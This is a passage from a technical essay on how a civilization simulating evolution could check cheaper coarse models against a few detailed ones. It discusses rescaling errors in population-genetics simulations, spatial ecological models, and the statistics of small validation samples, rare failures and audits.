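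One of the main outcomes was fixation, which is when a mutation spreads to every member of the population. In the richest model, a quarter of new mutations were neutral (they had no effect on fitness), about 71% were harmful and about 4% were beneficial. About 0.20% of the beneficial mutations fixed in the full simulations, but only about 0.05% did at factor 20, even after conversion.

A second model left out the beneficial mutations, and its errors were very different. In this model, rescaling by a factor of 20 produced an overestimate of about 140% in the share of harmful mutations that became fixed. The table gives the average errors for both models.

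| Outcome | Factor 2 | Factor 5 | Factor 10 | Factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With beneficial mutations* | | | | |
| Share of beneficial mutations that fixed | −6% | −24% | −48% | −73% |
| Share of harmful mutations that fixed | −0.2% | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.1% |
| Time for neutral mutations to fix | +1% | +2% | +2% | −3% |
| *Without beneficial mutations* | | | | |
| Share of harmful mutations that fixed | +4% | +23% | +63% | +141% |
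| Time for neutral mutations to fix | −4% | −19% | −49% | −85% |

The error in one model is hard to predict from the error in another. Rescaling barely changes the number of harmful mutations that fix in the first model, but multiplies it by 2.41 in the second. If the civilization used the second model's error to correct the first, it would turn a nearly perfect result into one that is 59% too low.

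A population's history can change both the size and the direction of an error. At a factor of 20, the fixation time of neutral mutations was 3.4% too short in a population of constant size, 10.2% too short in one that had halved, and 1.5% too long in one that had doubled. Applying the correction for the constant population to the doubled one would increase the error from 1.5% to 5%.

Dabi and Schrider also trained classifiers to tell rescaled runs from full ones. In the richest model, classifiers using only fixation times sorted every test run correctly, even at factor 2. The error at factor 2 was small, with the average fixation time only 1% too long, but runs of the same kind were so alike that the classifiers could still detect it.

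Dabi and Schrider found that at a rescaling factor of 2, many errors were below 1% and the simulations ran about three times as fast. At factor 5, their richest model ran about 14 times as fast, with errors below 15% for most outcomes. They call this model a stress test because it has more beneficial mutations than would usually be realistic. In a model with only neutral mutations, fixation times and the share of mutations that fixed stayed within 1% of the full simulation at every factor. But neighbouring mutations occurred together too often, and this error reached 16% by factor 20. Dabi and Schrider conclude that some rescaling will be acceptable for most purposes.

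### Extrapolating from coarse runs

If errors grow steadily with the scaling factor, the civilization might not need any full simulations. It could run the program at two coarse settings, draw a straight line through the results, and extend it to estimate the value at factor 1. Engineers often extrapolate like this from coarse grids to fine ones.

Dabi and Schrider's richest model shows how this can fail. The average time for neutral mutations to fix, in generations after conversion, was as follows.

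| Scaling factor | Average fixation time |
|---|---|
| 1 (full simulation) | 622 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 636 |
| 10 | 634 |
| 20 | 601 |

Between factors 20 and 10 the time rises by 33 generations, or 3.3 per unit. Extending this line to factor 1 gives

634 + 9 × 3.3 ≈ 664

The true fixation time is 622 generations, so the linear extrapolation is 42 generations too high. That is twice the error at factor 20, the coarser of the two runs. The linear extrapolation is inaccurate because the fixation time first rises with the scaling factor and then falls. A curve through the results at factors 5, 10 and 20 gives a closer estimate, about 631, but the uncorrected result at factor 2 is closer still.

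Comparing coarse runs with one another can also be falsely reassuring. The results at factors 5 and 10 are both at least 12 generations too high, but they differ by only 2 generations, so someone who had only those two might conclude that the scaling factor hardly matters.

Extrapolation isn't always harmful. As an illustration, here is what a line through factors 20 and 10 gives for four of the outcomes above.

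| Outcome | Error at factor 10 | Error after extrapolating to factor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for neutral mutations to fix, with beneficial mutations | +2% | +7% |
| Share of beneficial mutations that fixed | −48% | −25% |
| Time for neutral mutations to fix, without beneficial mutations | −49% | −17% |
| Share of harmful mutations that fixed, without beneficial mutations | +63% | −7% |

The line reduces the error in three cases out of four, sometimes by a lot. The coarse results don't show which case is the exception, but a few full simulations would.

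An accurate average can hide other errors. When the rescaling factor rose from 5 to 10, the average fixation time moved slightly closer to the truth, but the distribution of fixation times moved further from it. Dabi and Schrider therefore doubt that researchers can repair rescaled results by shifting them by the average error. The correction estimator has the same limitation because it corrects only the average it is applied to. A civilization that also wants to know how often extreme outcomes occur has to correct that frequency separately.

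### How many full simulations a check needs

Dabi and Schrider had 1,000 replicates per factor, far more than most researchers could run. To test whether fewer would be enough, they repeatedly drew random samples of 100 or 10 replicates and re-estimated the errors.

In the two human-like models tested, 10 replicates were often enough to recover the average errors, though individual estimates varied more. For the model without beneficial mutations, this was true of fixation times, the shares of mutations that fixed and the tendency of mutations to occur together. Ten replicates were less reliable for the shapes of distributions.

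This is encouraging for a civilization that can run only ten detailed histories, but each of these replicates contained much more information than a history that yields a single cooperation score. In the richest model, about 3,000 neutral mutations should fix during the recorded part of one full run, so the average fixation time from a single replicate is already precise.

The method failed in a model of fruit flies with strong selection. With 10 replicates, Dabi and Schrider could no longer recover any of the errors they had measured, and with 100 they recovered only some. To keep the computation manageable, they had simulated only 10,000 DNA letters, and a typical sample from the population had fewer than 20 mutations.

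The fruit fly models have a real population size of about 1.7 million, so full simulations would have taken too much computation. Dabi and Schrider therefore used runs rescaled by a factor of 20 as the baseline and compared them with runs rescaled by factors of 50 to 200. Beneficial mutations took 71% longer to fix at factor 200 than at factor 20, but the error in the baseline itself is unknown.

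The human-like results show how misleading such a baseline can be. Suppose 10 had been the lowest rescaling factor at which Dabi and Schrider could run the model that lacked beneficial mutations. Comparing factor 20 with factor 10, they would have found that a factor of 20 overestimated by 48% the share of harmful mutations that became fixed. The true overestimate was 141%, so correcting for only 48% would have left the result 63% too high. The civilization's detailed program could be a similarly poor baseline if it used simplified neurons because exact ones took too much computation.

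Rare events cause another difficulty. In the fruit fly model with weak selection, no harmful mutations fixed at factors 50, 100 and 200. The summary of results lists an error of 0 for their fixation times, which looks like perfect agreement, but there were no fixation times to compare.

Some researchers already check rescaling with a few test runs before relying on it. *Deleterious variation shapes the genomic landscape of introgression*, a study of how genes from one population spread through another, compared rescaling factors of 2, 5 and 10 with a full simulation. All three gave slightly different results from the full simulation, but 5 seemed accurate enough for the outcome of interest, so the study used it for most of its work.

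### Which errors theory predicts

Johri and colleagues wrote their 2026 review partly in response to such criticisms. They accept that rescaling can give wrong answers, but argue that theory can often predict when it will.

#### Quantities that survive rescaling

Some quantities stay the same after rescaling once time is converted, such as the average time a neutral mutation takes to fix and the number of mutations that fix over a given period. Others change by a known factor, so researchers can divide by that factor to recover the original values. A new mutation's chance of fixing is Q times as high in the small population, and the variance in fitness between individuals is Q² times as large.

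But some quantities depend on the logarithm of the population size, which rescaling doesn't preserve. An example is how long an unlucky neutral mutation survives before it disappears. For an idealized population of N individuals, the formula that Johri and colleagues give comes to about

2 × (ln(2N) − 1) generations

In a population of 10,000, mutations that eventually disappear last about 18 generations. When the population is scaled down by a factor of 20, to 500, they last about 12 generations, which becomes 236 when multiplied by 20 to convert back to the original timescale. The rescaled simulation therefore makes these mutations last about 13 times too long. It also has about 28% too few variable sites in the population as a whole, although small samples look normal.

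#### Selection that becomes too strong

The theory also assumes that a mutation's share changes only a little in each generation. Rescaling can violate this assumption because it makes selection stronger. Johri and colleagues give the example of a mutation that reduces fitness by 10%. With a rescaling factor of 100, it would reduce fitness by 1,000%, which is meaningless.

Similarly, in Dabi and Schrider's richest model, a beneficial mutation raises fitness by 5% in individuals with two copies, but by 100% at a rescaling factor of 20. Based on the distribution of effects they used, about one in six harmful mutations would reduce fitness by more than 100% at that factor.

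Fewer beneficial mutations fix in rescaled simulations because a mutation's chance of spreading rises less than proportionally with its advantage. In a full simulation, an individual with one copy of the mutation has about 2.5% more offspring than average. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, a single new copy has a 4.8% chance of escaping early loss and spreading. Rescaling by a factor of 20 raises the advantage to 50%, and for rescaling to work, the chance of spreading would also have to be 20 times as high, or 97%. It is only 58%, because many new mutations still die out by bad luck. Dividing by 20 to compare with the full simulation gives 2.9% instead of 4.8%, a fall of about 40%.

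Dabi and Schrider measured a fall of 73%, so there must also be another cause. The calculation treats each mutation in isolation, but about 225 new beneficial mutations arise each generation in this model, and many of them compete. This competition is also why far fewer than 4.8% fix even in the full simulations. Rescaling probably makes it worse. Dabi and Schrider point out that each rescaled genome receives more selected mutations per generation, before recombination has had time to separate them. With their settings, the number rises from about 0.2 per chromosome to 4.5 at a rescaling factor of 20.

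The two fruit fly models fit the theory well. With weak selection, a beneficial mutation's fitness advantage is only about 0.1% even at a scaling factor of 200, and the share of beneficial mutations that fixed was 3% lower than in the baseline. With strong selection, the advantage grows from 1% to 200%, and the share that fixed was 28% lower.

#### Why long chromosomes cause trouble

Recombination is the most serious problem that Johri and colleagues identify. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, its paired chromosomes swap segments at points called crossovers. Two genes on the same chromosome separate if an odd number of crossovers fall between them. Let d be the average number of crossovers between them. If crossovers occur independently, the chance r that the genes separate is

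r = ½ × (1 − e^(−2d))

Rescaling multiplies d by Q, but r cannot exceed one half. As a result, r grows almost in proportion to d for genes that are close together but hardly grows at all for distant genes, as this illustration for Q = 20 shows.

| Average crossovers between the genes (d) | Chance of separating | Chance after rescaling by 20 | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 19.6 times |
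| 0.01 | 1.0% | 16.5% | 16.6 times |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 49.1% | 5.4 times |
| 0.3 | 22.6% | 50.0% | 2.2 times |

Selection is 20 times stronger for all these genes, but recombination between distant genes increases by less than that. These genes therefore stay together too long relative to the pace of selection and interfere with each other's evolution more than they should. The last row corresponds to the two ends of Dabi and Schrider's chromosome, which has about 0.3 crossovers per generation in the full simulation and 6 at factor 20.

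Johri and colleagues tested coarse simulations of a stretch of a million DNA letters in a fruit fly population of one million. Selection against harmful mutations also removes neutral variation near them, and theory predicts that 74% of the neutral variation should remain. The simulations roughly matched this prediction at scaling factors of 100 and 200, which produced one and two crossovers per chromosome in each generation. At factors of 500 and 1,000, which produced five and ten crossovers, the simulations removed too much variation.

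Simulations published by Marsh, Kaushik and Johri in 2026, and cited in the review, show similar distortions in long stretches of chromosome. But around a single beneficial mutation, the statistics did not deviate from those expected even at large scaling factors, because such a mutation affects only a small region. Dabi and Schrider's results for a single beneficial mutation only partly match this finding. At a scaling factor of 20, the frequencies of neutral mutations were off by only 1.3%, but the beneficial mutation took 32% longer to fix, and neutral mutations occurred together 16% too often.

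Johri and colleagues advise simulating only short stretches of DNA. For fruit flies at a scaling factor of 1,000, they suggest about 80,000 DNA letters, enough for about eleven genes. They see no way to rescale whole chromosomes accurately unless crossovers are rare or absent. This would severely restrict a civilization interested in traits like intelligence, which depend on many genes spread over many chromosomes.

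They also recommend comparing several scaling factors when theory can't settle the choice, which is sensible as long as one of the factors is close to 1. Theory has the advantage of needing no detailed runs. But it covers rescaling so well because geneticists have had equations for genes in finite populations for decades. There is no comparable theory for predicting which properties of a nervous system are preserved when a table replaces it.

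### When the kind of model changes the answer

Rescaling mostly gets numbers wrong. Other simplifications can change what happens altogether, such as which species survives. In *The importance of being discrete (and spatial)* (1994), the mathematician Rick Durrett and the ecologist Simon Levin compared four ways to model the same populations:

- **Equations without space** track only the overall density of each type, as if every animal could meet every other.
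- **Patch models** divide whole animals into groups, with no map of where the groups are.
- **Equations with space** let densities vary from place to place, and treat animals as a substance that can thin out indefinitely.
- **Individual models** place whole animals on a grid, where they interact only with their neighbours.

All four models agreed in the first of three cases. In the second, the two with explicit space disagreed with the two without it. In the third, the two with whole animals disagreed with the two based on equations.

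Durrett (1999), in *Stochastic Spatial Models*, illustrates this with two types of animal, aggressive hawks and peaceful doves. Each number in the table is the rate at which the first type multiplies when it meets only the second, not counting deaths from crowding.

| Game | Hawk meeting hawks | Hawk meeting doves | Dove meeting hawks | Dove meeting doves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
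| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.7 |

In game 1, each type does better when it is rare. The equations that leave out space settle at 71% hawks, and both types survive in the other models too.

In game 2, each type does better when it is common. According to the equations without space, hawks take over if they start with more than 57% of the population, and otherwise doves do. In the models with explicit space, the starting shares don't matter. The stronger type establishes itself somewhere, and its territory grows until it covers everything.

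#### Peaceful animals that survive only as individuals

Game 3 is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each individual always does better by being selfish, but everyone suffers if all are selfish. If the share of hawks is p, hawks multiply at a rate of 0.9 − 1.5p and doves at 0.7 − 1.6p. The difference is 0.2 + 0.1p, so hawks always multiply faster. Even if only one animal in a million is a hawk at first, hawks outnumber doves within 70 units of time. Once hawks make up more than 60% of the population, both types decline. Durrett proves that in the equations without space, both eventually die out.

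In simulations with individual animals on a grid, both types survived. The hawks still multiply until both types begin to die out, but a few doves end up with no hawks near them. These doves start new colonies, which grow until a surviving hawk finds them and the cycle starts again. Different parts of the grid go through the cycle at different times, so the total numbers are fairly steady on a large grid. Durrett conjectures that the types coexist forever but has not proved it.

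The equations miss this because they cannot represent a place without hawks. In the equations, even a millionth of a hawk can remain among the doves and multiply. In a model that tracks whole animals, an area can have exactly zero hawks.

Such equations could mislead a civilization that wants to know how readily evolution produces cooperation. In a world like game 3, a coarse program that used them would predict that peaceful animals always die out, while a program that simulated individuals would show them surviving. Calibration couldn't remove this extreme discrepancy, because as long as hawks do better than doves in every mixture of the two, the equations end with only hawks or no animals at all, whatever the exact payoffs.

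Correcting the equations with detailed runs would still give the right average. But because the equations predict extinction every time, their results can't correlate with those of the detailed runs, so using them wouldn't reduce the number of detailed runs needed.

#### Bacteria that poison their neighbours

Laboratory experiments provide evidence for one of these disagreements. Some *E. coli* produce colicin, a toxin that kills other strains but not their own. Making it slows their growth. In *Allelopathy in Spatially Distributed Populations* (1997), Durrett and Levin modelled a population in which producers have a birth rate of 3, sensitive bacteria have a rate of 4, and both have a basic death rate of 1.

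In the equations without space, sensitive bacteria alone fill three quarters of the available places. When a few toxin producers arrive, only a quarter of the places are empty, so each producer has an average of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 births per unit of time. This is less than their death rate of 1, so they die out. Their toxin doesn't help because it is spread thinly over the whole population.

On a grid, toxin-producing bacteria that started in 1% of the places eventually took over when their toxin was strong enough. They formed clumps that grew. In this model, bacteria reproduce into neighbouring places, so when the toxin kills a bacterium at the edge of a clump, a producer has a good chance of filling the gap. With a toxin a third as strong, the sensitive bacteria won, even when they started rare.

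In 1981, Chao and a different Levin reported the same contrast in real bacteria. Producers could invade from small numbers in soft agar, where bacteria stay near their offspring, but not in a stirred liquid. Each model was therefore right about one environment. A coarse program calibrated only on bacteria in liquid could fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about bacteria in soil or on a leaf.

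Durrett and Levin then added a third strain that makes less toxin but grows faster than the main producers. Each strain can beat one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors. In the equations only one strain ever survives, but on a grid all three were still present after 50,000 units of time, each usually filling at least 15% of the places. A civilization that used the equations to study biodiversity would expect too few strains. Simplification can also lead a model to predict too many species. Buttel, Durrett and Levin (2002), in *Competition and Species Packing in Patchy Environments*, note that some models of competition allow an unlimited number of species to coexist if they treat space and population size as continuous, but not if the number of places is finite.

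#### Using the equations as a warning

Durrett and Levin suggest that the behavior of the simple equations can show when they are likely to be wrong. If the equations lead to the same mixture of types from every starting point, as in game 1, the types will probably coexist in the more detailed models too. If the outcome depends on the starting shares, a model with space will probably have a single winner. If the equations cycle, or behave like game 3, individuals in space may coexist in shifting patterns that the equations can't show. Mathematicians have proved parts of this scheme, mostly for animals that move quickly or interact over long distances, while other parts rest on simulations.

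The civilization could use a similar rule to decide where to use its detailed runs. It could begin with equations that take little computation, and add space and individual animals wherever the equations show signs of error. Simulated animals that follow three or four rules on a grid are very unlikely to feel anything, so the civilization could find errors of this kind without simulating nervous systems. However, this method detects only errors that come from leaving out space or individuals. It would not detect errors that come from leaving out animals' abilities to learn, remember or recognize one another, which a table of survival rates is most likely to miss.

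## Why a small check can miss a bias

Geneticists could measure the errors of rescaling because they could run a thousand full simulations. A civilization trying to spare simulated animals might have ten detailed histories. Even if these agree well with their coarse counterparts, ten pairs are far too few to establish that the coarse program is accurate or to justify no longer running detailed histories.

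### How large a bias ten pairs can reveal

The sample-size formula for single lives also applies to pairs of histories. Let δ (delta) be the coarse program's average bias. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the civilization needs

pairs = 7.85 × variance of the differences within pairs / δ²

For a 95% chance of detection the constant rises to 13.0, according to *The experimental design of postmortem studies*.

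With ten pairs, the smallest bias that the civilization can reliably detect is √(7.85/10), or about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences. This is slightly optimistic because the formula assumes that the standard deviation is known. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation for groups smaller than about 30. For ten pairs, the exact calculation gives about 1.0 standard deviations.

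In the running example, if both programs' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.95, the differences have a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2. Ten pairs are therefore enough to reliably detect only biases of about 3 points or more. Detecting a bias of 1 point takes about 80 pairs, almost as many detailed histories as the 100 that the coarse runs were meant to replace. For smaller biases, the number of pairs needed quickly becomes impractical. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* calculates that detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, about half a point here, takes 351 participants.

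None of this matters much if the civilization always corrects the coarse average by the difference it observed. The correction has a standard error of 1 whether or not the difference is statistically significant. The danger is that the civilization will drop the correction when the ten pairs show no significant difference. Suppose the coarse scores are 2 points too high. Ten pairs will fail to show a significant difference more than half the time. If the civilization then reports the uncorrected average of 3,610 coarse runs, the standard error appears to be 0.17, but the average is 2 points too high. Even if the ten pairs have an average difference of zero, the bias could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.3 to 2.3.

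### Failures that ten runs usually miss

The formula suits a coarse program that is slightly wrong in every history. A program could also be right in nearly all histories and badly wrong in a few. For example, a survival table might work well until some species begins to teach its young, which the table can't represent.

If this happens in 1% of histories, the chance that ten random ones include none of them is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

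| Share of histories that go differently in detail | Chance that ten runs miss them all | Runs needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new treatment on a few patients and see no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the highest rate of side effects that is still compatible with none among n patients:

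highest rate = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For ten patients the limit is 26%, because a side effect that common would still spare all ten of them 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, but not that it is low.

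Even if all ten pairs agree, the failure rate could still be 26%. If a failure can change the score by up to 100 points, the coarse average could then be off by 26 points.

### When the estimated error is zero

Suppose the two programs agree exactly in 99% of histories, and in the other 1% the detailed score is 100 points higher. The coarse program's scores are then 1 point too low on average. With ten pairs, the civilization would see one of these results.

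| Failures among ten pairs | Probability | Estimated shortfall | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 20 | 13 |

In nine cases out of ten, the civilization would conclude with no uncertainty that the coarse program is perfect, even though the correct standard error for ten pairs is 3.1.

The correction estimator is still unbiased here. Multiplying each possible estimate by its probability and adding the results gives exactly 1, the true value. But a single set of ten pairs can only give an estimate of 0, 10, 20 and so on. "Unbiased" describes the average over many repetitions, and a civilization that runs the design once gets one of the results in the table. Its estimate will most likely be 1 point off, and otherwise at least 9 points off.

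A significance test doesn't help. With one failure among ten pairs, the estimated shortfall is only one standard error from zero, which isn't significant. The usual test at the 5% level would need four failures, which happens about twice in a million tries.

A small pilot can also give a wrong estimate of how many detailed runs are needed. If the coarse scores have a standard deviation of 10 and failures are equally likely at any score, the true correlation is 0.71. Reaching a standard error of 1 then takes 99 detailed runs, even with unlimited coarse ones. A pilot with no failures has a correlation of 1, which implies that no more detailed runs are needed. If the pilot has one failure, the estimate rises to about 1,000, and following it would mean simulating some 900 histories' worth of suffering unnecessarily.

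#### Kurtosis

Statisticians measure this kind of unevenness with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 98 in the example. It rises when most of the variance comes from a few extreme values.

Kurtosis determines how far an estimated variance can be trusted. With n pairs, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of the true variance, is

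√((kurtosis − 1 + 2/(n − 1)) / n)

If the differences are normally distributed, ten pairs give an error of 47%, which is rough but usable. If the differences have a kurtosis of 98, ten pairs give an error of 312%, and the civilization would need about 440 pairs to bring it down to 47%.

The problem is well known in multilevel Monte Carlo, because the method uses estimated variances to decide how many runs each level gets. Giles notes that yes-or-no outcomes such as the digital option have a large fourth moment, so estimating their variance takes more samples. In *Stochastic Simulation*, lecture slides adapted from Giles, Reisinger shows how large the kurtosis can be when outcomes are 0 or 1. If the finer program gives the higher result with a small probability p and the lower one with a small probability q, the kurtosis of the difference between the two programs' results is about 1/(p + q).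 Reisinger says that ten samples are often enough for a rough variance but that rare outliers require many more.

The software that Reisinger describes prints a warning when the kurtosis is very large, but the warning can appear only after a failure has turned up in the sample. Even then, the kurtosis of ten numbers can never exceed about 8. The software also prevents a variance of zero by setting a minimum equal to half of what the trend from the previous level predicts. A civilization with only a survival table and a simulated nervous system has no such trend, but it could set a minimum by judgement.

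#### No rule can guarantee the answer

A cleverer stopping rule would not remove the problem. In *On non-asymptotic optimal stopping criteria in Monte Carlo simulations*, Bayer, Hoel and colleagues studied the common rule of sampling until the estimated standard error is small enough. They tested a version that used the true variance on a distribution with occasional very large values. When the permitted risk of a miss was small compared with the permitted error, the answers missed the target more often than they should have. They then designed a more cautious rule that also uses the third and fourth powers of the deviations. It was more reliable and only slightly less efficient, but it would not help if all ten differences were zero, because their powers would be zero too.

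Bahadur and Savage proved that no rule can guarantee a given accuracy without some advance limit on how extreme the values can be. That limit has to come from outside the sample, and even with one, the guarantee can require a very large sample. If the civilization knows only that no difference can exceed 100 points in either direction, it needs about 74,000 pairs, under a standard inequality for bounded quantities, to be 95% sure of the bias to within 1 point.

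### Making rare failures less rare

A more practical approach is to find out where failures are likely and sample there more often. In *Importance sampling for a robust and efficient multilevel Monte Carlo estimator* (2019), Ben Hammouda, Ben Rached and Tempone did this for reaction networks, which are models of randomly reacting molecules. The same mathematics describes epidemics and the growth of viruses. One of their models estimates how many of ten randomly decaying molecules are left at the end. At the finest level, nearly all of 100,000 pairs of simulations ended with identical counts. Ben Hammouda and colleagues call this catastrophic coupling, because almost none of the pairs show how the two levels differ.

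The remedy applies while the two simulations still have the same outcome but their reaction rates have begun to differ. The program then raises the chance that the two separate, and later gives the result a smaller weight to compensate. In the decay model, the share of identical pairs fell to about 80%. The table shows the kurtosis at the finest level for all three models.

| Model | Usual method | With importance sampling |
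|---|---|---|
| Decay | 2,191 | 5.1 |
| Gene activity | 3,290 | 5.8 |
| Enzyme reaction | 1,130 | 5.9 |

For the decay model, estimating the variance to within 47% would take about 9,900 pairs with the usual method and 19 with importance sampling. The total computing time for a given accuracy fell to about 30% of its original value in the gene model and 18% in the enzyme model.

This remedy works because both levels contain the same reactions, so the program can calculate exactly how much it has changed the odds. A survival table and a nervous system share no such steps, but the civilization can still choose which histories to repeat in detail. Suppose the coarse program flags 5% of histories as unusual, perhaps because a long-lived social species appears in them, and this group contains nine tenths of all failures. The civilization could repeat five flagged histories and five others, no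 more than before, then weight the two groups' average differences by 5% and 95%. The standard error would fall from 3.1 to 1.6, which would otherwise take 38 random pairs, and the chance of missing every failure would fall from 90% to 37%.

Unflagged histories still need some chance of being sampled. In this example, a tenth of the failures occur in histories that look ordinary, so sampling only flagged histories would miss them.

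Among other remedies for yes-or-no outcomes, Giles prefers splitting, in which the program stops just before the result is decided, runs the last step several times with different random numbers, and averages the results. With splitting and a more accurate time-stepping scheme, halving the time step reduces the variance of the correction for a digital option by about 65%, instead of 29%. If the civilization ran the last 1% of each detailed history ten times instead of once, it would add about 9% to the number of detailed lives. This helps only if chance events near the end decide the outcome, and not if the two programs diverged a hundred million years earlier.

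### Outcomes nobody compared

The pairs provide evidence only about the outcomes that someone compares, so a program can predict cooperation well and still be wrong about aggression. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to simulations. A check that covers a thousand generations can't reveal an error that takes a hundred thousand to build up, and small errors in fitness can take that long.

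Chaudhuri and Willcox point out that the correlation between the two programs has to hold for the particular statistic the civilization wants. Suppose their scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.95. If the civilization only asks whether each history scores above average, the correlation between the yes-or-no answers is 0.80, so the share of detailed runs still needed rises from 10% to 36%.

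The civilization should list its outcomes before looking at any results. Otherwise it may notice the outcomes that agree and forget the rest, or mistake a chance difference for a real one. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Keeping the overall risk at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each outcome, so detecting the same bias takes 1.9 times as many pairs.

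If the aim is to correct the averages rather than test them, extra outcomes can add very little work, because every detailed history can be scored for all of them. Giles's rule is to make enough runs for the outcome that needs the most. For instance, if ten pairs are enough for cooperation but aggression needs 30, the civilization has to run 20 more detailed histories or accept a less precise answer about aggression.

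### Conditions outside the sample

If all ten detailed histories take place on mild, wet planets, they provide almost no evidence about cold, dry ones. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that the correlation between two models can change with conditions. This makes it risky to choose the number of runs from a single overall correlation.

A stress test uses extreme conditions. High and low values of temperature, gravity and land area give eight combinations, so running one detailed history for each would almost double the original ten. Each would be a crude test, because if the differences have a standard deviation of 3.2, a single pair reliably reveals only a bias of about 9 points or more. A stress test is therefore useful for checking whether the coarse program breaks down completely on some kind of planet, but it can easily miss moderate errors.

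The civilization can make stress tests much smaller by running short episodes. Running eight troops of 50 animals for 20 generations requires simulating about 8,000 lives, compared with about 10³⁵ for eight complete histories. Such a test would show whether animals on a cold planet survive as often as the table predicts, but not whether they ever become intelligent.

### A coarse program chosen because it passed

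The correction estimator is unbiased only if the civilization chooses its coarse program without looking at the detailed runs it uses for the correction. In practice, programmers try several versions and keep the one that best matches those runs.

Suppose there are 20 versions, all of which score cooperation 3 points too high. Ten pairs measure each version's bias with a standard error of 1, so some versions look better than others by luck. If these errors are independent, the version that looks best will seem only about 1.1 points too high on average. The civilization would then subtract 1.1 points instead of 3, leaving its answer 1.9 points too high. The usual formula would still give a standard error of 1, because it doesn't account for the 19 rejected versions. The errors are likely to be correlated when every version is compared with the same ten detailed histories. That makes the distortion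 smaller, but the chosen version still looks better than it is.

To guard against this, the civilization can hold out some detailed runs and not use them to choose the program. If it uses ten histories to choose the program and ten new ones to measure its bias, the answer is unbiased again, but it has to simulate ten more histories, or about 10³⁵ lives. The held-out runs work only once. If the programmers revise the program after a bad result and test it on the same ten histories, they are again using the check sample to choose the program. Five rounds of revision with fresh runs each time would require 50 held-out histories.

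It would be better to choose among versions mostly without using detailed histories. Records of real animals can eliminate many bad versions, and so can simulations of intermediate detail, if those simulations are unlikely to feel anything. The civilization can then save the held-out histories for checking the version it intends to use.

A less obvious mistake is to use a slightly different coarse program in the pairs than in the thousands of unpaired runs, for example because someone fixed a fault in only one of them. The correction would then fit the wrong program. Reisinger describes a consistency check for such errors, which tests whether separately estimated averages add up as they should, within the limits of chance. A simple version compares the average coarse score in the pairs with the average in the other coarse runs. This needs no new detailed lives, but with ten pairs it would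 detect only a large mismatch.

### When the detailed program is wrong

Multifidelity methods reproduce the detailed program's answer, including its errors. If both programs leave out parasites, their results could match perfectly in every pair of runs and still be wrong about a world that has parasites.

Giles divides the average squared error into the variance of the estimate and the square of the most detailed model's bias. Suppose that model's average is 2 points too high and the estimate has a standard error of 1. The typical error is then √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 points. With four times as many runs, the standard error falls to 0.5, but the typical error is still 2.1. Beyond some point, more detailed runs cause suffering without noticeably improving the answer.

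Engineers can estimate the remaining bias if their models form a regular sequence. If each refinement changes the average half as much as the one before, and the last changed it by 2 points, all further refinements together should change it by another 2. Reisinger's software makes this estimate from each of the last three refinements and uses the largest, in case one of the changes was small by chance. The civilization could try the same with several models of a neuron, from simple to elaborate. But the animals in all of these simulations might be sentient, so each pair of simulations would contain two sets of animals that could suffer. The trend also wouldn't reveal the effect of an ingredient, such as parasites, that is missing from every model.

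Records of real evolution can reveal such a gap if the civilization leaves some of them out of calibration. Comparing the detailed program with those records may require a few detailed runs, preferably short, under the conditions they describe.

### Random audits

A check made at the start may not remain valid, because the civilization will ask new questions and its coarse histories may reach conditions that the first ten never did. To guard against this, the civilization can audit each batch of coarse histories by picking a few at random and repeating them in full detail. It should pick them only after the coarse runs have finished, so that nobody can treat the selected ones differently.

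Auditing can easily require simulating more lives than it avoids. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1% of histories, the civilization needs 299 audits. Those audits involve about 3 × 10³⁶ lives, three times as many as running 100 detailed histories and no coarse ones. For a single question, the civilization can't both avoid most of the suffering and rule out a rare failure.

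The comparison is more informative if the same coarse program is used for many questions. Suppose the civilization studies 30 separate questions and repeats ten randomly chosen histories in detail for each. It then has 300 pairs of coarse and detailed histories without any separate audits. If none shows a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1% across the kinds of history it sampled. This works only if the program stays the same, or if nobody used the old detailed histories to revise it.

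Audits can also be adaptive. *The Potential of Adaptive Design in Animal Studies* notes that equal group sizes waste resources when some groups are more informative than others, as is often the case, and that interim results may show that an experiment needs fewer or more animals. The civilization could start with a low audit rate everywhere and raise it for any kind of planet where a failure appears, while still auditing the others occasionally. The civilization would have to weight the results to account for each history's chance of selection.

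The civilization could use some of the runs it saves by stopping early to make the check larger. Neumann and colleagues argue that laboratories should use the animals they save through sequential designs to enlarge their samples, because many animal experiments are too small to be reliable. The civilization has a stronger reason than laboratories do to keep its samples small, but when an experiment is too small to answer its question, its animals suffer for nothing.

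Auditing episodes takes far less computation than auditing whole histories. A set of 299 troops, each with about 1,000 lives, contains about 300,000 lives and gives a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1% of troops. The audits would miss an error that takes more than 20 generations to appear, or one that happens once in a whole history. Catching those errors requires complete detailed histories, and a civilization that won't run enough of them has to accept that it may have missed one.

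## Weighing the suffering saved against the risk of error

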